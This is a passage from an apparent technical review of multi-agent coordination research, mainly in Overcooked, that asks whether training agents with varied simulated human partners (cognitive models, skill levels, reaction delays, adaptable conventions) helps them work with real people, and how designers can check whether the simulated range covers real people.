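The formulas in the table describe how losses grow but don't predict their size. If an interaction lengthens from 400 steps to 40,000, $\log^3 H$ grows about 5.5-fold and $\sqrt{H}$ grows tenfold, but $\log^3 H$ stays larger until $H$ reaches about 24 million. For a task that lasts a few minutes, the table therefore doesn't show that the agent loses less when types are clearly different. The factors omitted from the table can matter more. If the second partner in the corridor steps back 80% of the time instead of 50%, $\delta$ falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the bound for clearly different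 types rises more than 256-fold. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this bound may exaggerate the effects of $\delta$ and $M$.

### Why one type can still do badly

Training maximizes the average score across types, so even the best history-dependent policy may do badly with some of them. Suppose a designer could write a policy that scores at most 5 points below the best possible with each of 20 equally common types. The policy with the best average must then have an average shortfall of at most 5, or 100 in total over the 20 types. This limit on the total still allows all 100 points to fall on one type, which is why Chen and colleagues' upper bounds contain an extra factor of $M$, the number of types.

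Traits such as reaction time are continuous, so the simulator will never draw a real person's exact value. In that case, what matters is how many simulated partners are close to the real one. If a policy exists that falls short by at most $C$ with every type, the trained policy's shortfall with the real person is at most

$$\frac{C}{\nu} + L\varepsilon,$$

where $\nu$ is the share of simulated partners within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that person, and $L$ is how quickly the trained policy's reward changes with distance. If $C$ is 5 and 2% of the simulated partners are close enough, the first term is 250.

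This is another reason not to widen ranges unnecessarily. If three traits are independent and uniform, doubling all three ranges cuts the share of simulated partners near a typical person to an eighth and makes the first term eight times as large. If very few simulated partners resemble the real one, the shortfall can again be proportional to $H$.

### Do trained agents learn to identify their partners?

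Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best history-dependent policy, but in practice it may not. Laidlaw and Dragan found that agents with memory did no better in Overcooked than agents without it. A more recent experiment found a clear benefit from memory, and its design may explain the difference.

In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents with a recurrent network, whose memory is a list of 128 numbers carried from one moment to the next. Each simulated partner had one speed for preparing ingredients and another for serving soup, set by making it wait 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 steps between actions. The agent could decide which of the two jobs its partner should do. Training did not reward the agent for predicting its partner's behaviour or estimating the partner's speed.

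The researchers then tested the agents in five kitchens with waits of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. The recurrent agent scored higher overall than both an agent without memory and a recurrent agent trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at.

Mon-Williams and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the partner's speeds from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent spent more time with its partner. A successful probe shows only that the memory contains the information, but the way this agent divided up the work suggests that the agent was also using it.

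The researchers then trained another agent with the same variety of partners but did not let it assign jobs. Its memory contained much less information about the partners' speeds, even less than the memory of the agent trained with a single partner. An agent whose own actions were faster also settled on a policy that ignored its partner. Variety among the partners was therefore not enough to make an agent learn to tell them apart, but the agent did learn to when doing so changed what it should do. This fits the theory, because an agent loses nothing by not knowing its partner's type if the same actions are best with everyone.

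This may be another reason why memory made so little difference in Laidlaw and Dragan's experiment, since their agents couldn't assign jobs.

#### Partners who change, and agents who can't see them

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained an agent with partners who sometimes changed speed partway through an episode. In the tests, the partner switched halfway from being fast at one job to being fast at the other. Soup production recovered after the switch in all three kitchens where the researchers tried this, and the agent moved the partner to the job it was now faster at.

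In another experiment, the agent could see only its own position, the direction it faced and what it held. Its partners ranged from almost perfectly competent to almost entirely random, and it had to judge their ability from how its own work was going. With unfamiliar partners, it delivered an average of 9.43 soups per episode. A similar agent trained with only one partner delivered 5.8, and one without memory delivered 1.08.

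In the experiments with partners of different speeds, the researchers kept only the best of five training runs in each kitchen, so a designer who trains once may get a worse agent. All the partners were programs that accepted whatever job the agent gave them. A human cook may ignore the assignment, which would give the agent less reason to learn what the cook is good at.

### Recognizing a strategy

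A designer can also give the agent an explicit procedure for identifying what kind of partner it has. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces *TALENTS*, a method that sorts recorded behaviour into a few strategies and trains the agent to respond to each.

The recordings come from artificial agents playing Overcooked together. A neural network learns to compress a stretch of play into a short list of numbers from which it can predict the player's next actions. A clustering algorithm then groups similar lists, and each group is treated as one strategy. During training, the network generates partners from these groups, and the agent is given the group its partner came from.

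With a new partner, the agent has to work out the group for itself. It starts with equal weights on all $K$ strategies. If strategy $c$ gave probability $p_c(b)$ to the action $b$ that the partner has just taken, the weights change as follows:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p_c(b)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

The left-hand formula gives more weight to strategies that predicted the action well, and $\eta$ sets how much more. The right-hand formula, called fixed share, gives every strategy a small minimum weight in case the partner changes strategy. The agent then acts as if its partner were following the strategy with the largest weight.

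Suppose there are two strategies, with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$. The partner follows the first strategy for 100 actions and then switches to the second. Each action is three times as likely under the strategy the partner is using as under the other. With fixed share, the second strategy overtakes the first four actions after the switch. Without it, this would take 101 actions, because the first 100 would only cancel out the earlier evidence.

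The researchers tested this by replacing the partner halfway through a game. A version of *TALENTS* without fixed share didn't recognize the new partner and earned less in the second half.

#### Results with artificial partners and people

The researchers compared *TALENTS* with GAMMA, which also generates training partners but doesn't sort them into strategies, and with an agent trained directly on the original population. They tested all three with 12 unfamiliar artificial partners. When the original population consisted of agents with varied preferences, *TALENTS* scored 842 in an open kitchen, GAMMA scored 574, and the directly trained agent scored 470. In a kitchen where neither cook can work alone, *TALENTS* scored 57 and the directly trained agent scored 79. The researchers suspect that many of the partners generated for that kitchen were too incompetent for the agent to learn much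 from them.

They also recruited 119 people online. Each person played three four-minute rounds, one with each agent, in one of three kitchens. Teams with *TALENTS* scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other agents. People also rated it more fluent and trustworthy than the directly trained agent. Judging from the reported statistics, the score comparison included about 86 people after exclusions, and those ratings included about 64.

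The researchers trained *TALENTS* without any human recordings, so this is good evidence that an agent can learn to adapt to people from artificial partners alone. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from identifying the partner's strategy, because *TALENTS* was also trained differently from the agents it was compared with. The researchers could have separated the two effects by also testing people with a version that never updated its weights.

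### Estimating what a partner can do

A person who can't lift heavy objects has that limitation in every task, whereas a strategy learned in one kitchen may not carry over to another task. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates a list of the partner's abilities that the agent can reuse across tasks. Each entry is 1 if the partner has the ability and 0 if not.

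After each task, the program draws 500 possible lists of the partner's abilities. For each list, it plans how the team would have done the task if the partner had only those abilities, and compares the plan with what happened. It keeps the lists whose plans come close enough. If more than half of the lists it has kept include an ability, the agent assumes that the partner has it.

In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated human corrected the robot whenever it tried an action that conflicted with the human's plan. For a partner with few abilities, these corrections fell from about 75% of actions to under 5%, and for one with many abilities they fell to under 30%.

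In a version of Overcooked with ten abilities, the program misjudged about two of them after five tasks. The agent gave its partner fewer impossible jobs, but two of the three types of partner corrected it nearly as often as before. There were many good ways to make each dish, so knowing what the partner could do didn't reveal which way it would choose. An agent would also need to learn the partner's preferences.

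Tisnikar and colleagues then collected 225 games from 15 people. The game itself stopped players from doing certain things, such as picking up vegetables, so the researchers knew the correct answers. The original method rarely found a match because it compared each player with a single ideal plan. An improved version generates up to 50 different plans for each list of abilities and accepts the list if any of them is close to what the player did. Each type had three restrictions or thereabouts:

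| Players' restriction | Wrong abilities, original method | Wrong abilities, improved method |
|---|---|---|
| No vegetables | 49% | 29% |
| No cutting or delivering | 75% | 39% |
| No plates or delivering | 46% | 27% |

The improvement is large, but the errors are still high. The improved method was hardly more accurate than assuming that every player could do everything. That assumption gets 30% of the abilities wrong for players who couldn't handle vegetables and for players who couldn't handle plates or deliver. For players who couldn't cut or deliver, it gets 20% wrong, or 40% if the restriction also covered handling the two knives. The researchers worked only from recordings, so they didn't test whether the estimates would help an agent during a game with a person.

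### Estimating how quickly someone forgets

If the simulated partner is a cognitive model, the agent can estimate the model's parameters directly. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) does this for memory. Its simulated user sees an object in the bottom room of a T-shaped maze, then has to walk to the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each of the user's memories of having seen the object has a probability $\theta$ of disappearing. If $\theta$ is 0.4, a single memory has only an 8% chance of surviving five steps.

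Each user knows how forgetful it is and plans accordingly. A user with perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the correct arm. At $\theta = 0.4$, it stays to look at the object several times. At 0.7, it sometimes forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, it guesses without looking. These differences in behaviour make it possible to estimate $\theta$.

The difficulty is that an observer sees the user's actions but not what the user currently remembers. Zhu and colleagues estimate both with a nested particle filter. It keeps a set of candidate forgetting rates and, for each of them, a set of guesses about what the user still remembers. After every action, it updates them as follows:

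1. Let the memories in each guess fade at that candidate's rate.
2. Work out where a user with those memories would believe the goal to be.
3. Calculate how likely that user would be to take the observed action.
4. Give more weight to the candidates and guesses that made the action likely.

If $w_i$ is the weight of forgetting rate $\theta_i$, $v_{ij}$ is the weight of guess $j$ under that rate, and $\ell_{ij}$ is the probability from the third step, then

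$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i \sum_j v_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}}{\sum_k w_k \sum_j v_{kj}\,\ell_{kj}}.$$

For example, suppose the only candidate rates are 0 and 0.7, with equal weights, and the user turns back towards the bottom room. If that turn has a 2% probability at a rate of 0 and a 30% probability at 0.7, the weight of 0.7 rises to 94%.

#### How accurate the estimates were

The researchers tested the method on users with eleven forgetting rates from 0 to 1. After 100 steps, the average estimate was within 0.009 of the true rate. The error had fallen by 90% after 45 steps, and most of the improvement came in the first 20 to 30 steps, or two to three trips through the maze. Forgetting rates were harder to estimate for users who chose their actions more randomly.

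Some rates were also hard to tell apart. In one example with a true rate of 0.4, the program could not at first distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, though it eventually settled on 0.4. Such confusion may do little harm if users at both rates need the same help. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant that could do nothing, remind the user of the object for a small penalty, or suggest an action for a larger one. It rarely interrupted users with rates up to 0.3. It gave reminders to users at both 0.4 and 0.6, usually just before they had to choose an arm. For users at 0.9 or above, who would forget a reminder at once, it relied more on suggesting the action.

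All these users were simulated, and they forgot in exactly the way the program assumed. Each user's true rate was also one of the candidates, so the experiment satisfied Chen and colleagues' assumption by design. The program attributes every return to the bottom room to forgetting or random choice, so it would probably mistake a person who likes to double-check for a forgetful one.

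## Have agents trained with varied simulated partners done better?

Training with varied simulated partners has produced better agents in several experiments, but the most direct test of randomizing a cognitive model's traits found little benefit. The clearest success with real people came from varying the simulated partners' skill, without a cognitive model.

### A simulated cook with ten traits

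Knott and colleagues carried out the direct test in four Overcooked kitchens that they designed for it. They programmed a simulated cook that keeps a list of jobs, chooses one, such as putting an onion in the pot, and then works out how to get there. Ten settings control its choices:

| Trait | What it controls | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Greediness | Chance of taking the most urgent job instead of planning for both cooks | 0 to 1 |
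| Planning depth | Number of jobs in a joint plan | 1 to 4 |
| Attention | Chance of leaving a job that the other cook seems to be doing | 0 to 1 |
| Persistence | Chance of keeping the current goal at each step | 0 to 1 |
| Pausing | Chance of doing nothing at each step | Within 0.2 of the fitted value, which averaged 0.6 |
| Thinking time | Tendency to wait after finishing part of a job | 0 to 0.4 |
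| Compliance | Chance of stepping aside after a collision | 0 to 1 |
| Route planning | Chance of allowing for the other cook when choosing a route | 0 to 1 |
| Rationality coefficient | How reliably the cook takes the shortest route | 1 to 20 |
| Random action | Chance of a random action at each step | Always 0 |

The settings that the researchers fitted to recordings of people were too similar to each other, so they chose more varied ones by hand and played several games with the cooks to check that the cooks still seemed human. The new settings made large differences to behavior. A cook that pauses on 40% of steps acts three times as often as one that pauses on 80%. A cook with a compliance of 0 never steps aside after a collision, so in a narrow corridor the agent always has to give way.

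Knott and colleagues prepared a fixed pool of cooks, usually 20, and drew one from it for each episode rather than drawing new traits every time. For one pool, they picked the settings by hand to make the cooks as different as possible. For another, they drew the settings at random from all the legal values. For comparison, they trained agents with a single cognitive cook that had the best-fitting settings, with one clone of human players, with 20 clones, and with a mixture of 10 clones and 10 cognitive cooks. All the agents had a memory, so they could in principle adapt to whichever cook they met.

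### Testing for rare situations

Like an average score, a study with people can miss rare failures. If 1 user in 1,000 does something unusual, a study with 100 people has about a 90% chance of including no such user. Knott and colleagues found in early trials that people also played too differently from one another for a small study to measure how robust an agent was. They therefore borrowed unit testing from software engineering, where programmers list awkward cases and check that the program handles each one.

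Each of their tests puts the agent in a situation where the right action would be obvious to a person, then checks whether the agent takes it within a time limit. There are ten kinds of test in three groups:

- Five kinds cover unfamiliar situations, such as finished soup sitting on a counter or an agent that is holding the wrong object.
- Three kinds cover awkward partners. In one, the partner blocks the dispenser that the agent needs, and the agent should pick up the same object from a counter.
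- Two kinds involve a partner who stands still or acts at random. The agent should notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

The researchers wrote several versions of each test, with small changes such as moving a plate, because irrelevant details can change what a trained agent does. They also measured average reward with 20 unfamiliar partners, half of them clones and half cognitive cooks. No people took part in either evaluation.

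Clones and cognitive cooks can take the tests too, and they did very differently:

| Simulated cook | Unfamiliar situations | Awkward partners | Noticing over time | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive, fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The cognitive cook earned only 8% more reward than the clone, but it handled nearly four times as many of the unfamiliar situations. Its planning rules work anywhere in the kitchen, whereas a clone has no examples to imitate in situations the recorded players never reached. The comparison may favor the cognitive cook, because the same researchers wrote its rules and the tests, and may have based both on the same idea of sensible play.

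The third group of tests is also less demanding than intended. With its most capable settings, the cognitive cook passed 75% of them despite having essentially no memory of what its partner has done.

### More clones helped, but more cognitive cooks didn't

Agents trained with 20 clones instead of one did better on the tests and earned more reward on average. Using 20 hand-picked cognitive cooks instead of one usually made no difference or made the agents worse on both measures. This surprised the researchers, because the clones differed only in their random starting weights and so varied far less than the cooks.

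A robust training partner didn't reliably produce a robust agent either. Agents trained with a single cognitive cook handled unfamiliar situations better than agents trained with a single clone, but did about as well or worse on the other measures. That advantage disappeared when training episodes started from situations in the human recordings. This change improved nearly all the test scores, whichever partner the agent trained with, but average reward stayed the same or fell. The agents had therefore partly lacked practice in unusual situations, which varied partners provide only indirectly.

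Randomly drawn cognitive cooks were better training partners than hand-picked ones on average across the four kitchens. The main exception was a kitchen with a corridor that only one cook can pass through at a time. There, agents trained with the hand-picked cooks earned much more reward and did much better on the tests of noticing over time. Adding more cognitive cooks, up to 500, slowly improved every measure. But agents trained with any pool of only cognitive cooks did significantly worse than agents trained with the pool of clones or the mixed pool.

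The mixed pool offers only limited support for variety. Its agents did about as well on the tests as agents trained with 20 clones, and they earned significantly more average reward. However, the partners used to measure that reward were half clones and half cognitive cooks, the same combination the agents had trained with, and the whole gain came from the corridor kitchen.

None of the trained agents passed more than 65% of the tests.

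### Was there too much variety?

Knott and colleagues suspect that the cognitive cooks were so different from one another that the agents couldn't learn to work with all of them. To investigate, they used another kitchen and trained a separate agent with each of the 20 hand-picked cooks. Some of these agents were much better than others, which the researchers took as support for their explanation.

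The result shows that some cooks are better training partners than others, but not that combining them overloads the agent. A pool could also do badly because the agent learns little from several of its members.

Two other results are hard to explain by variety alone. The hand-picked pool, chosen to be as diverse as possible, did worse than the random one, and the agents improved as the number of cognitive cooks rose to 500, even though a larger pool has more kinds of behaviour to learn. Gaps in the small pool would explain the second result better. The hand-picked cooks differed in nine traits, so even if each trait could only be high or low, there would be 512 combinations, and 20 cooks would cover at most 4% of them. An agent can learn the quirks of 20 particular cooks without learning to work with someone whose traits fall between theirs.

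The networks may also have been too small or undertrained, as the researchers acknowledge. The fully connected layers had 64 units each, and training stopped once reward hadn't improved for 5 million steps. Training a larger network for longer on the same pool would test this, but they left it for later work.

The single cook had the settings that best matched human players, while the researchers had deliberately moved the other cooks away from those settings. Agents trained with the pool therefore had partners that were more varied but also less realistic, and the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and realism.

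### Partners of different skill

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found a large benefit from variety, in agents and with people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, gets partners of different skill from ordinary self-play:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself and from different random starting weights.
2. Save three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained.
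3. Train a new agent with partners drawn from these 96 versions, which no longer learn.

Agents trained from different starting weights develop different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a kitchen. The saved versions add different levels of skill without extra training, since they are earlier stages of the fully trained agents.

The researchers tested how much the range of skill mattered by training other agents with only the fully trained versions. They also tried varying the design of the partners' networks, including whether they had a memory. The table gives the average number of soups delivered per episode across five kitchens:

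| Training partners | With a clone of people | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained, one network design | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained, four network designs | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Three skill levels, one network design | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, four network designs | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Adding the less skilled partners more than doubled the number of deliveries with the clone. Different network designs helped when all the partners were experts, but not when their skill varied.

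Removing the weaker partners also cut the pool from 96 to 32, but the smaller pool is unlikely to explain the difference. In another experiment, the researchers trained an agent with only 12 partners, made up of four self-play agents saved at three stages each, and it still delivered 8.4 soups with the clone. Twelve partners of mixed skill were therefore much more useful than 32 experts. Increasing the number of self-play agents from 4 to 32 raised deliveries from 8.4 to 10.6, and a further increase to 128 had almost no effect.

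#### The test with people

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute rounds with different agents and earned 10 cents for every dish served. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with the agent that had trained only with experts. Those teams also did better than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a group that had trained together, or an agent trained with a model that imitated human players.

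People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to each of the others, although the preference over the clone-trained agent only just reached statistical significance. In two of the kitchens, they sometimes preferred a different agent. The clone-trained agent may have been at a disadvantage because its clone had learned from only half of the five games the researchers recorded in each kitchen.

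The comparison with the expert-only agent is the strongest evidence in this section that training with varied partners helps an agent work with real people. The two agents used the same learning method, and neither trained on human recordings. However, the training partners didn't vary in a cognitive trait. A human beginner already knows what an onion is and tries to put it in the pot, so an untrained network is a poor model of one.

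Training with varied partners may have helped simply by preparing the agent for slow ones. The researchers noticed that people spent little of each round moving, which an agent trained only with expert partners would never have encountered. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had trained with partners who got little done, and in most kitchens it moved more than any of the other agents, which suggests that it collided and waited less. If the agent mainly had to learn to work with slow partners, a designer might get much of the benefit by making expert partners pause at random, but the experiment didn't include such partners.

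### Partners with human reaction times

In their spacecraft game, Simmons and colleagues tested a range of traits taken from laboratory measurements. Each simulated partner sees the screen 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average. A key press takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to have an effect, and the partner then needs 120 to 150 milliseconds to recover before it can act again. The researchers drew each partner's three averages uniformly from these ranges. Releasing a key doesn't start a new set of delays, because stopping an action takes people less effort than starting one.

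The partners also miss small changes in speed and tilt. They notice a change only when it is large enough relative to the last value they noticed, so a slow change builds up until they see it. One random number $p$ between 0 and 1 sets both kinds of sensitivity:

$$w_{\text{tilt}} = 0.045 + 0.035\,p, \qquad w_{\text{speed}} = 0.07 + 0.04\,p.$$

A partner with a $p$ of 0 notices a 7% change in speed, and one with a $p$ of 1 needs an 11% change. At very low speeds, noticing such small percentage changes would take superhuman eyesight, so the researchers set a minimum change below which no partner notices a difference. The same $p$ also sets how well a partner judges tilt, so a partner who judges speed well also judges tilt well. This avoids some of the unrealistic combinations that come from drawing traits independently, although the researchers assumed the link instead of measuring it.

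Each partner first learned to fly the whole craft alone, then controlled only the side thrusters while the agent learned to control the main engine. Neither can land without the other, so the agent can't make up for a weak partner by doing all the work, as it often can in Overcooked. Both receive 100 points for a precise landing and lose 100 for a crash, with smaller rewards and penalties along the way.

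#### The apparent gain with unfamiliar partners

The researchers compared agents trained with these delayed partners to agents trained by three other methods. The first was a version of Fictitious Co-Play with 15 self-taught partners, each at three skill levels. The second used a population of 46 networks, in which each learner trained with the other 45. In the third, an agent and one partner learned together. The delayed-partner method and the first two alternatives all gave the agent 45 training partners, so pool size can't explain differences between them.

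For each method, Simmons and colleagues trained ten agents. Every agent then flew with 15 new partners from each of the four sources, for a total of 96,000 episodes. The middle two columns of this table contain the published averages, and the last one follows from them by arithmetic:

| Agent's training partners | New partners from the same source | New partners from the other three sources | Other sources, leaving out delayed partners |
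|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed partners | 203.4 | 266.6 | 266.6 |
| Population | 277.9 | 242.9 | about 268 |
| Three skill levels | 280.1 | 232.6 | about 258 |
| One partner, learning together | 242.7 | 222.7 | about 247 |

The agent trained with delayed partners scored 63 points higher with the other kinds of partner than with its own kind, while every other agent scored lower with the other kinds. Much of the difference comes from how hard each set of partners is to fly with, so it isn't strong evidence that delayed partners teach more general skills.

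All four agents did worst with the delayed partners. These partners lower the score with familiar partners for the agent trained with them, and the score with unfamiliar partners for the other three. Leaving them out reduces the population agent's drop from 35 points to about 10 and the skill-level agent's from 48 to about 22, and the agent that learned with one partner scores slightly higher than before.

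The researchers acknowledge that the starting scores differ, so they make a fairer comparison between two agents at a time, using only partners from sources that neither agent trained with. On that measure, the agent trained with delayed partners was 4.5 points behind the population agent and 4.0 ahead of the skill-level agent, and neither difference was statistically significant. It was 27.5 points ahead of the agent trained with a single partner.

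Training with delayed, inconsistent partners therefore did not measurably worsen the agent's performance when it later flew with competent ones. With new delayed partners, the agent did about 21 points better than the skill-level agent, though the plausible range for that lead is from almost nothing to 44 points. Its 10-point lead over the population agent could be due to chance.

The delayed partners differed from one another far more than partners in the other pools did. Every agent's scores across the delayed pool had a standard deviation above 100 points, compared with 7 to 29 for the other pools. But the sampled traits may not explain all of that spread, because some partners may have learned to fly badly.

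The researchers had compared the simulated partners' solo flying with that of a few people, but the agents hadn't yet flown with any people when the paper came out in October 2026. The paper describes a planned study in which 100 people will each play 20 episodes with each kind of agent. The researchers will count their hypothesis as supported only if the agent trained with delayed partners does significantly better than all three others.

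### Varying how closely players follow human habits

Another way to vary simulated people is to start from a clone and change how strongly each player pursues reward. Bakhtin et al. (2023) used this idea in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete to control most of a map, and in the no-press version they can't talk. They often need to coordinate, but helping others isn't always in a player's interest.

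Self-play has the same weakness in Diplomacy as in Overcooked. Bakhtin et al. describe an earlier agent, DORA, which learned without recordings of human play. It was superhuman in a purely competitive two-player version, but in the full game it played poorly with anyone except copies of itself.

Their own method gives each simulated player a reason to stay close to human play. If $\tau(b \mid s)$ is the probability that a clone of human players would choose action $b$, the simulated player maximizes its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from $\tau$. A number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. For a single choice with known values $Q$, the solution is

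$$h_\lambda(b \mid s) \propto \tau(b \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,b)/\lambda\big).$$

If the clone chose every action equally often, this would be the Boltzmann rule with a $\beta$ of $1/\lambda$. The clone adds human habits that the ordinary Boltzmann rule leaves out. For example, suppose two moves are worth 10 and 9, but people choose the worse one 80% of the time because it is familiar. A player with a $\lambda$ of 10 chooses the better move 22% of the time, close to the human rate of 20%. With a $\lambda$ of 1 it chooses the better move 40% of the time, and with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 it almost always does.

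Bakhtin et al. use a distribution of $\lambda$ values instead of a single value, so simulated players can range from ones that play almost like a person to ones that aim almost only to win. The agent learns to respond well to these players during the same training that produces the model of them.

The researchers entered two agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, who ranged from beginners to experts. Both agents had a higher average score than every other participant who played more than two games. They ranked first and third on a chess-style rating system.

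This is impressive evidence from play with real people of very different abilities, but it only partly supports randomizing partners. The agents also used human recordings, a planning algorithm and extensive reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from their tournament rank how much the range of $\lambda$ contributed. In Diplomacy, a player can also gain from other people's mistakes, unlike in a cooperative task.

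### Partners who can adapt up to a point

The simulated partners in Fictitious Co-Play and the spacecraft game don't learn, so the agent has to do all the adapting. In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) point out that such an agent learns to follow its partner even when the partner could easily switch to something better. For example, a new chef might go along with an inefficient division of work without finding out that the others would be happy to change it.

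Their method varies how adaptable the partners are. A convention here is a way of working that succeeds if both partners follow it, and some conventions earn more than others. The method has four steps:

1. Train a set of partners who each follow one convention.
2. Pair every partner with every other, and group partners who score well with the same people into conventions.
3. Train a second set of partners who can each adapt to some of the conventions, but not all.
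4. Train the agent with both sets.

With this mixture, the agent can't know in advance whether its partner will change, so it has to try a better convention and see if the partner adopts it.

Whether an agent should try to move its partner to a better convention depends on the mix of partners. Suppose a task lasts 20 rounds, the partner's current convention earns 1 point a round, and a better one earns 2. The agent needs four rounds without points to find out whether the partner will switch. If the partner switches, the agent earns 32 points instead of 20. If not, it earns 16. Trying is better on average only if more than a quarter of partners can switch, so an agent trained entirely with partners who cannot switch would be right never to try.

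#### Results with fixed and adaptable partners

Sriraman and colleagues used three tasks. In one, both players repeatedly have to choose the same action out of eight. In another, they have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the last, they build an object together in one of five ways, taking turns to apply tools. The table shows the results when every convention had a different value, for the version that groups partners by similarity and for the best of seven alternatives in each case. Scores are on a scale up to 100, though many partners couldn't follow the conventions needed to reach 100:

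| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed partners: best alternative | Adaptable partners: ConventionPlay | Adaptable partners: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 | 37.4 | 52.6 | 48.1 |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 | 56.5 | 66.1 | 53.7 |
| Building an object | 44.7 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 14.5 |

The gain with adaptable partners was largest in the building task. The other agents often got stuck there because each player waited for the other to commit to a way of building the object.

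In the matching game, the ConventionPlay agent usually tested a fixed partner for three to six rounds before adopting the partner's convention, whereas most of the other agents did so within one to three. This testing lowered its score only a little in that game, but more in some other versions of the tasks. When all conventions were equally good, so testing had no benefit, it scored 83 with fixed partners in the building task, compared with 90 for Fictitious Co-Play.

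Most of the adaptable partners in the table resembled the ones in ConventionPlay's own training, because the researchers generated both in the same way. They also wrote some adaptable partners by hand and found the same pattern with those. However, all the partners were programs. A person might get annoyed if an agent keeps trying to change how they work, and might stop cooperating.

A separate experiment kept the same partners but changed how often the agent trained with each one. The researchers modified the matching game so that some conventions were much harder to discover than others, which left very few partners in the training pool who followed the harder ones. The agent scored up to 40% higher when they chose a convention at random and then a partner who followed it than when they chose from the whole pool with equal probability. The rebalanced training mix matched the test mix by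 design, because the test partners followed each convention equally often. With real people, the designer would need to know how common each convention is.

### Why some populations helped and others didn't

As in the experiments by Mon-Williams and colleagues, differences between partners seem to have mattered most when they called for a different response from the agent. An agent should share the work with an expert partner but do all of it if its partner stands still. If its partner is adaptable, the agent has a reason to suggest a better convention. Many of the differences between Knott and colleagues' cognitive cooks may not have changed the agent's best action. For instance, how often a partner reconsiders its goal may hardly affect what the agent should do, as long as the partner still delivers the onions.

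The agent must also be able to respond usefully to differences between its partners. Strouse and colleagues could include completely untrained partners because in most of their kitchens one cook can make soup alone. Simmons and colleagues left such partners out when they adapted the method to the spacecraft. An untrained partner controlling the side thrusters would crash the craft repeatedly whatever the agent did, so the agent would learn nothing.

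More training and larger networks may have helped too. Strouse and colleagues trained each agent for a billion steps, which took three to eight days, using network layers of 256 units. Knott and colleagues' largest runs took two days, with layers a quarter of that size. This fits the idea that Knott and colleagues' agents lacked the capacity to learn from varied partners, but the comparison is inconclusive because the two teams also used different learning algorithms, kitchens and partners.

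An agent's score also depends on how closely the test partners resemble its training partners. The agent trained with both clones and cognitive cooks did best with a mixture of the two, and ConventionPlay did well with partners made by its own procedure. Tests with real people avoid this bias because none of the methods produced the partners. Among these experiments, however, only Fictitious Co-Play tested agents trained with and without a particular kind of variety with people.

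A direct test of randomized cognitive traits would compare two agents with the same network and the same amount of training. One would train with a cognitive model whose traits stay at typical human values, and the other with the same model but with traits drawn from a realistic range. Both would then work with people they had not trained with. Knott and colleagues came close to this test, but they tested their agents with programs instead of people, and their varied simulated cooks were also less realistic than the single one.

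The planned spacecraft study will test agents with strangers, but it can't isolate the effect of varying the training partners because none of its agents trained with delayed partners who all have the same traits. If the agent trained with varied delayed partners does best, the reason could be the partners' variety or just their delay.

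## How can designers tell that real people fall outside the sampled range?

Before running a study with the finished agent, designers can use recordings of people doing the task to check in several ways whether the simulated partners cover real people. Each check misses something, because a person can fall outside the sampled range in four ways.

### Four ways of being outside

The simplest case is a person with a trait value that the simulator never draws. The simulated spacecraft partners of Simmons and colleagues see the screen with an average delay of 80 to 110 milliseconds, so a player with an average delay of 150 milliseconds falls outside their range.

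A person can also combine ordinary parameter values in a way that the simulator doesn't. The simulated spacecraft partners' senses of speed and tilt are linked, so none of them has a sharp sense of speed and a dull sense of tilt, although a real player might.

Some behaviour doesn't match any parameter setting, which means the model is misspecified. For example, no value of $\beta$ produces a cook who always walks round the left of a table.

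People change during a task. A beginner may be slow in the first minute and quick by the fifth. The training loop keeps a partner's traits fixed for the whole episode, so this beginner may resemble one simulated partner at the start and another at the end, without matching any single one throughout.

Each problem needs a different remedy. The designer can widen a range, draw linked traits separately, add a missing trait or let traits drift during an episode. Widening every range would cover the player with the long delay but not the cook who always goes left.

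The table shows what the main checks can detect, assuming the designer fits the model with any parameter value it allows, not just the sampled ones.

| Check | Value beyond the range | Unsampled combination | Behaviour no setting reproduces | Change during the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the model to each person | Yes | Yes, by comparing traits in pairs | No | Only by fitting early and late play separately |
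| Simulating each person's play from the fitted model | No | No | Yes, with the right measurement | Yes, with the right measurement |
| Comparing the model with a flexible predictor | No | No | Yes | Only if the predictor uses earlier play |
| Comparing all real and simulated recordings | Yes, without identifying it | Yes, without identifying it | Yes, without identifying it | Only if the measurements keep the order of play |

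### Fitting each person

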